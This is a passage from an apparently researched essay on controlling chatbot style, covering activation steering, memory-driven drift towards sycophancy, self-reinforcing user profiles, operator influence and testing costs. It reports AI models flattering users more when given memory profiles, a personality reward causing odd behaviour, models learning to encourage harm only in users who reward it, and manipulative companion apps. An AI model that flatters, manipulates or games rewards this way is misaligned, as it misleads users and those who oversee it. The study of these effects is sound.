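The word "harmed" might get a gate of 0.9 for bias, and "the" a gate close to 0, so the method mainly corrects "harmed". Training moves the activations of bad answers towards those of good ones. It also penalises changes to activations that were already good, the use of many directions at once, and overlap between directions. Finally, the method rescales each edited activation to its original size.

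In writing tests for traits such as helpfulness and coherence, this method beat the best earlier steering method in 55.8% of comparisons, a modest improvement. Keeping the directions at right angles doesn't guarantee that the traits will behave independently, as researchers found when they tried it with warmth and sycophancy.

Steering can also damage the writing. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) tested ways of making Llama 3.1 8B less toxic. Two LLM judges compared the altered model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of the unaltered model. A win rate of 50% for the altered model means no loss of quality.

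| Method | Win rate, GPT-5-mini as judge | Win rate, Sonnet 4.6 as judge | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 23.0 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 50.3% | 48.1% | 24.1 |
| Selective steering, gentlest setting | 44.4% | 46.5% | 26.8 |
| Full steering | 38.4% | 39.6% | 48.6 |

Full steering doubled the perplexity and made the text more repetitive. The instruction did almost no harm, but an instruction that the model ignored would also score about 50%, so a fair comparison must include how much each method reduced toxicity. One advantage of steering over an instruction is that the developer can apply it at every token, however long the conversation becomes.

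### Memory and drift towards agreement

Presets, dials and steering all need somebody to choose a setting, whereas a memory feature automatically selects what to keep from a user's conversations and adds it to later prompts. The stored facts can affect an answer's manner as well as its content, sometimes unhelpfully. A record that someone is training for a marathon after an injury can improve the model's advice about a sore knee, but it may also make the model's tone too encouraging when the person ought to rest.

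Drift is an unintended change in style over a conversation, across settings or from one model version to the next. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether information about a user causes it. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini in place of their usual one. On average, each sent 90 queries and built up about 34,000 tokens of conversation.

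The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, where the community had decided in each case that the person was in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversations as context, and with a memory profile. A model had written the profile by going through the conversations 5,000 tokens at a time and noting the salient details. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted one as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

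| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The changes are estimates from a regression that allowed for the students' gender and politics, neither of which made a significant difference.

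In three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, mattered more than the information in it. Giving the model the same instruction with a stranger's profile would help to separate the two. If they are right, a developer could reduce the problem by rewording that instruction, without giving up memory.

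Some drift occurs without any information about the user. The team also filled the context with unrelated conversations, mostly about facts and writing tasks, matched in length to each student's own. Sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. So for Gemini, most of the 12-point rise with real conversations may have come from the length of the context rather than from information about the user. Llama's figures are less reliable, because it produced gibberish with 55% of the unrelated contexts and 38% of the students' own, and the researchers excluded those cases.

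These tests gave the models a finished conversation history, so they don't show when the drift begins. The drift may come from imitation, since the history contained replies written by other models, and GPT 4.1 Mini was sycophantic in 73% of cases even without context. Meta's character models copied emojis from earlier messages, and they might copy an agreeable manner in the same way.

The answers were also limited to 75 words, which leaves little room for tactful criticism. The judge matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. Neither problem explains the increases, because the limit and the judge were the same with and without context. The more important limitation is that the dilemmas weren't the students' own. If the context had covered two weeks of a user's real quarrel, the model might have taken the user's side more often, or it might have had enough information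 to identify the user's mistake.

GPT 5.1 was the newest of the five models, and its results suggest that drift towards agreement is avoidable. One model isn't enough to show that newer models in general no longer drift this way.

Jain and colleagues also looked for drift in political explanations. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain a policy the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes, and had the students rate how closely each explanation matched their views. Conversations alone made no significant difference. But where a model could accurately describe a student's politics, its explanations were rated 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to the student's views on a four-point scale.

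This isn't obviously a fault, since someone on the left who asks for a healthcare policy may be glad to get one they could support. But nobody had asked for a policy chosen to suit their politics, and the students would normally see only one version. A reader who gets a policy they like on every subject may come to think there are no serious alternatives.

Drift across settings and versions can affect people who never change a setting. OpenAI's reward for its "Nerdy" personality led the model to mention goblins to users who hadn't chosen that personality. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* still listed Nerdy as a choice when the December 2025 controls arrived, but it was gone from OpenAI's menu by September 2026. Anthropic is turning users' custom styles into skills but leaving those skills switched off, so someone who relied on one will get Claude's ordinary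 manner until they find the new setting. GPT-4o became more flattering in April 2025 even for users who had changed nothing.

### When a profile learns from its own effects

Jain and colleagues built each profile once and did not update it. A product that keeps updating its profile from users' reactions has a further problem, because those reactions depend on what the profile has already led the model to write.

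Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up to 60% of answers, whether long or short. The system tries five of each. By chance, the long answers get four thumbs-up and the short ones get two, so the scores are 80% and 40%. The system then always picks the style with the higher score. As the user rates more long answers, their score settles at about 60%, which is still above 40%. The system never writes another short answer, so it never corrects the 40% score, and the mostly positive ratings in its records don't reveal the error.

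The system has to keep trying the style with the lower score, because more data from the same loop won't help. If it made 20 of the next 200 answers short, we would expect 12 of them to get a thumbs-up. The score for short answers would then be 14 out of 25, or 56%, close to the 60% for long ones. The drawback is that the user would occasionally get an answer in a style they may really dislike.

In this example the user's taste stays the same. The problem is harder when the model's style changes that taste. Someone who gets agreement every day may come to find ordinary disagreement rude and rate it lower. The profile would then match the user's current taste, but it would also have helped create it. To detect this, a developer would need to freeze the profiles of some randomly chosen users, let the others keep updating, and compare the two groups' preferences after several months.

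The closest evidence on such loops comes from Williams and colleagues. Their models learned, through training rather than user profiles, to encourage harm only in users who would reward it. A profile that records what each user rewards could give a model the information it needs to do the same.

### Who controls the setting

The company that runs a chatbot usually has more control over its manner than the user does. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality* tells developers that instructions in the system prompt can set verbosity, structure and "decision-making style" across all interactions. These instructions can therefore affect more than tone, and users normally can't see them.

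A shop could tell its assistant to sound certain when it recommends an extended warranty. Zhou and colleagues found that people usually rely on unhedged answers, so the assistant could sell many more warranties by leaving out "it depends how long you keep your appliances", without saying anything false. The same unhedged style would be helpful in an answer about the shop's opening hours. An intimate style can also benefit the operator, as it did in the companion apps that responded to goodbyes by making users feel guilty.

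A political campaign might go further and give each voter a different argument. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary conversations can reveal enough about people's politics to do this. Their participants mostly asked about coursework, software and daily life, yet GPT 4.1 Mini described the politics of 71% of them at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. The models then wrote explanations closer to those views. This is evidence that models can tailor political explanations, but not that tailoring persuades people, since someone can agree with an explanation without having changed their mind.

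Tailoring can get too much credit because tailored messages often contain more arguments as well. Suppose that a plain message moves opinion by three points and a tailored one, with twice as many claims, moves it by eight. A third message, with all the extra claims but no tailoring, would separate the two effects. If it moved opinion by seven points, the tailoring would have added only one. Someone would also need to check the claims, because rewarding a model only for changing minds does not favour true claims over false ones, and a false claim is easier to miss when a message contains many.

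Users can misuse settings as well. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that people could exploit SteerLM's toxicity dial, although it also has legitimate uses, such as writing a villain in a game or testing a safety filter. On 100 hostile prompts, turning the dial from 0 to 9 raised the average toxicity score from 0.063 to 0.104, a small change on a scale that runs to 1.

A more ordinary misuse is to ask for nothing but agreement. A user can write "always back me up" in their instructions, or a memory feature can infer the preference without an explicit request. Forbidding this everywhere would be too strict, since someone rehearsing a speech may want an uncritical audience for ten minutes. But a saved instruction still applies a month later, when the same person asks whether they were wrong to shout at their sister. Flattery made people less willing to mend a quarrel in Cheng and colleagues'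 experiments, so the setting can also harm the sister, who didn't choose it.

### How much choice to offer

The case for giving users control starts with the fact that somebody at the company has to choose the defaults, such as how long and how cheerful the answers will be. Training on average preferences also serves people with unusual tastes badly. Dong and colleagues argue that it is better to give developers explicit control over a model's values than to dictate values they can't adjust. This seems clearly right for length, jokes and emojis, which are matters of taste.

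Letting users choose a model's style increases the amount of testing it needs. ChatGPT's seven personalities, combined with three settings for each of four characteristics, give 7 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 567 versions. Asking each version 500 questions would produce 283,500 answers to check, and the next model would need the same number again.

A standard engineering method for reducing this burden is to test every pair of settings instead of every combination. Here, 21 well-chosen versions would cover every pair. Testing them would catch a fault that appears when Friendly is combined with extra warmth, but could miss one that requires a third setting. It also can't cover custom instructions and memories, which differ for every user. Jain and colleagues conclude that tests without context may seriously underestimate sycophancy in real use, so a developer should at least include some realistic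 memory profiles.

The alternative to testing everything is to limit how far style can vary. Dong and colleagues suggest letting users control only some attributes unless they can show an acceptable reason for controlling the others. They had already left labels such as hate speech out of SteerLM's user controls because they always want those labels set to zero. Jain and colleagues suggest that models may be able to detect when they are mirroring a user, so a system could intervene in tasks where mirroring is unwelcome. OpenAI's promise that personalities don't change its safety rules is another such limit, though it needs checking in each version.

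Limits should be tighter for some traits than for others. Length can vary widely if the system keeps the warnings and corrections that a reader needs. Expressed confidence should depend on how likely the answer is to be right, so it is a poor candidate for a user setting. None of ChatGPT's four characteristics controls it. A user might reasonably ask for numbers instead of words such as "probably", but not for the system to say 90% when its estimate is 60%.

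Warmth is harder to classify because, although people have good reasons to want it, Ibrahim and colleagues found that even instructing a model to be warm can make it less accurate, especially when the user is mistaken. A developer who offers a warmth control should test it at its warmest setting, with a memory profile loaded and a user who is confident in a false belief.
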